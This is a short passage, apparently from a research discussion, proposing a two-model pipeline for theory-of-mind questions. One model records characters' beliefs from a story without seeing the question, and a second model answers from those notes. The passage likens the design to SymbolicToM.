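One model could read the story and write down the characters' beliefs without seeing the question, so it could not fit its notes to a guessed answer. A second model could then answer from those notes alone. The notes would have to cover every group of characters that a question might name. SymbolicToM already works much like this, with a program keeping the records.
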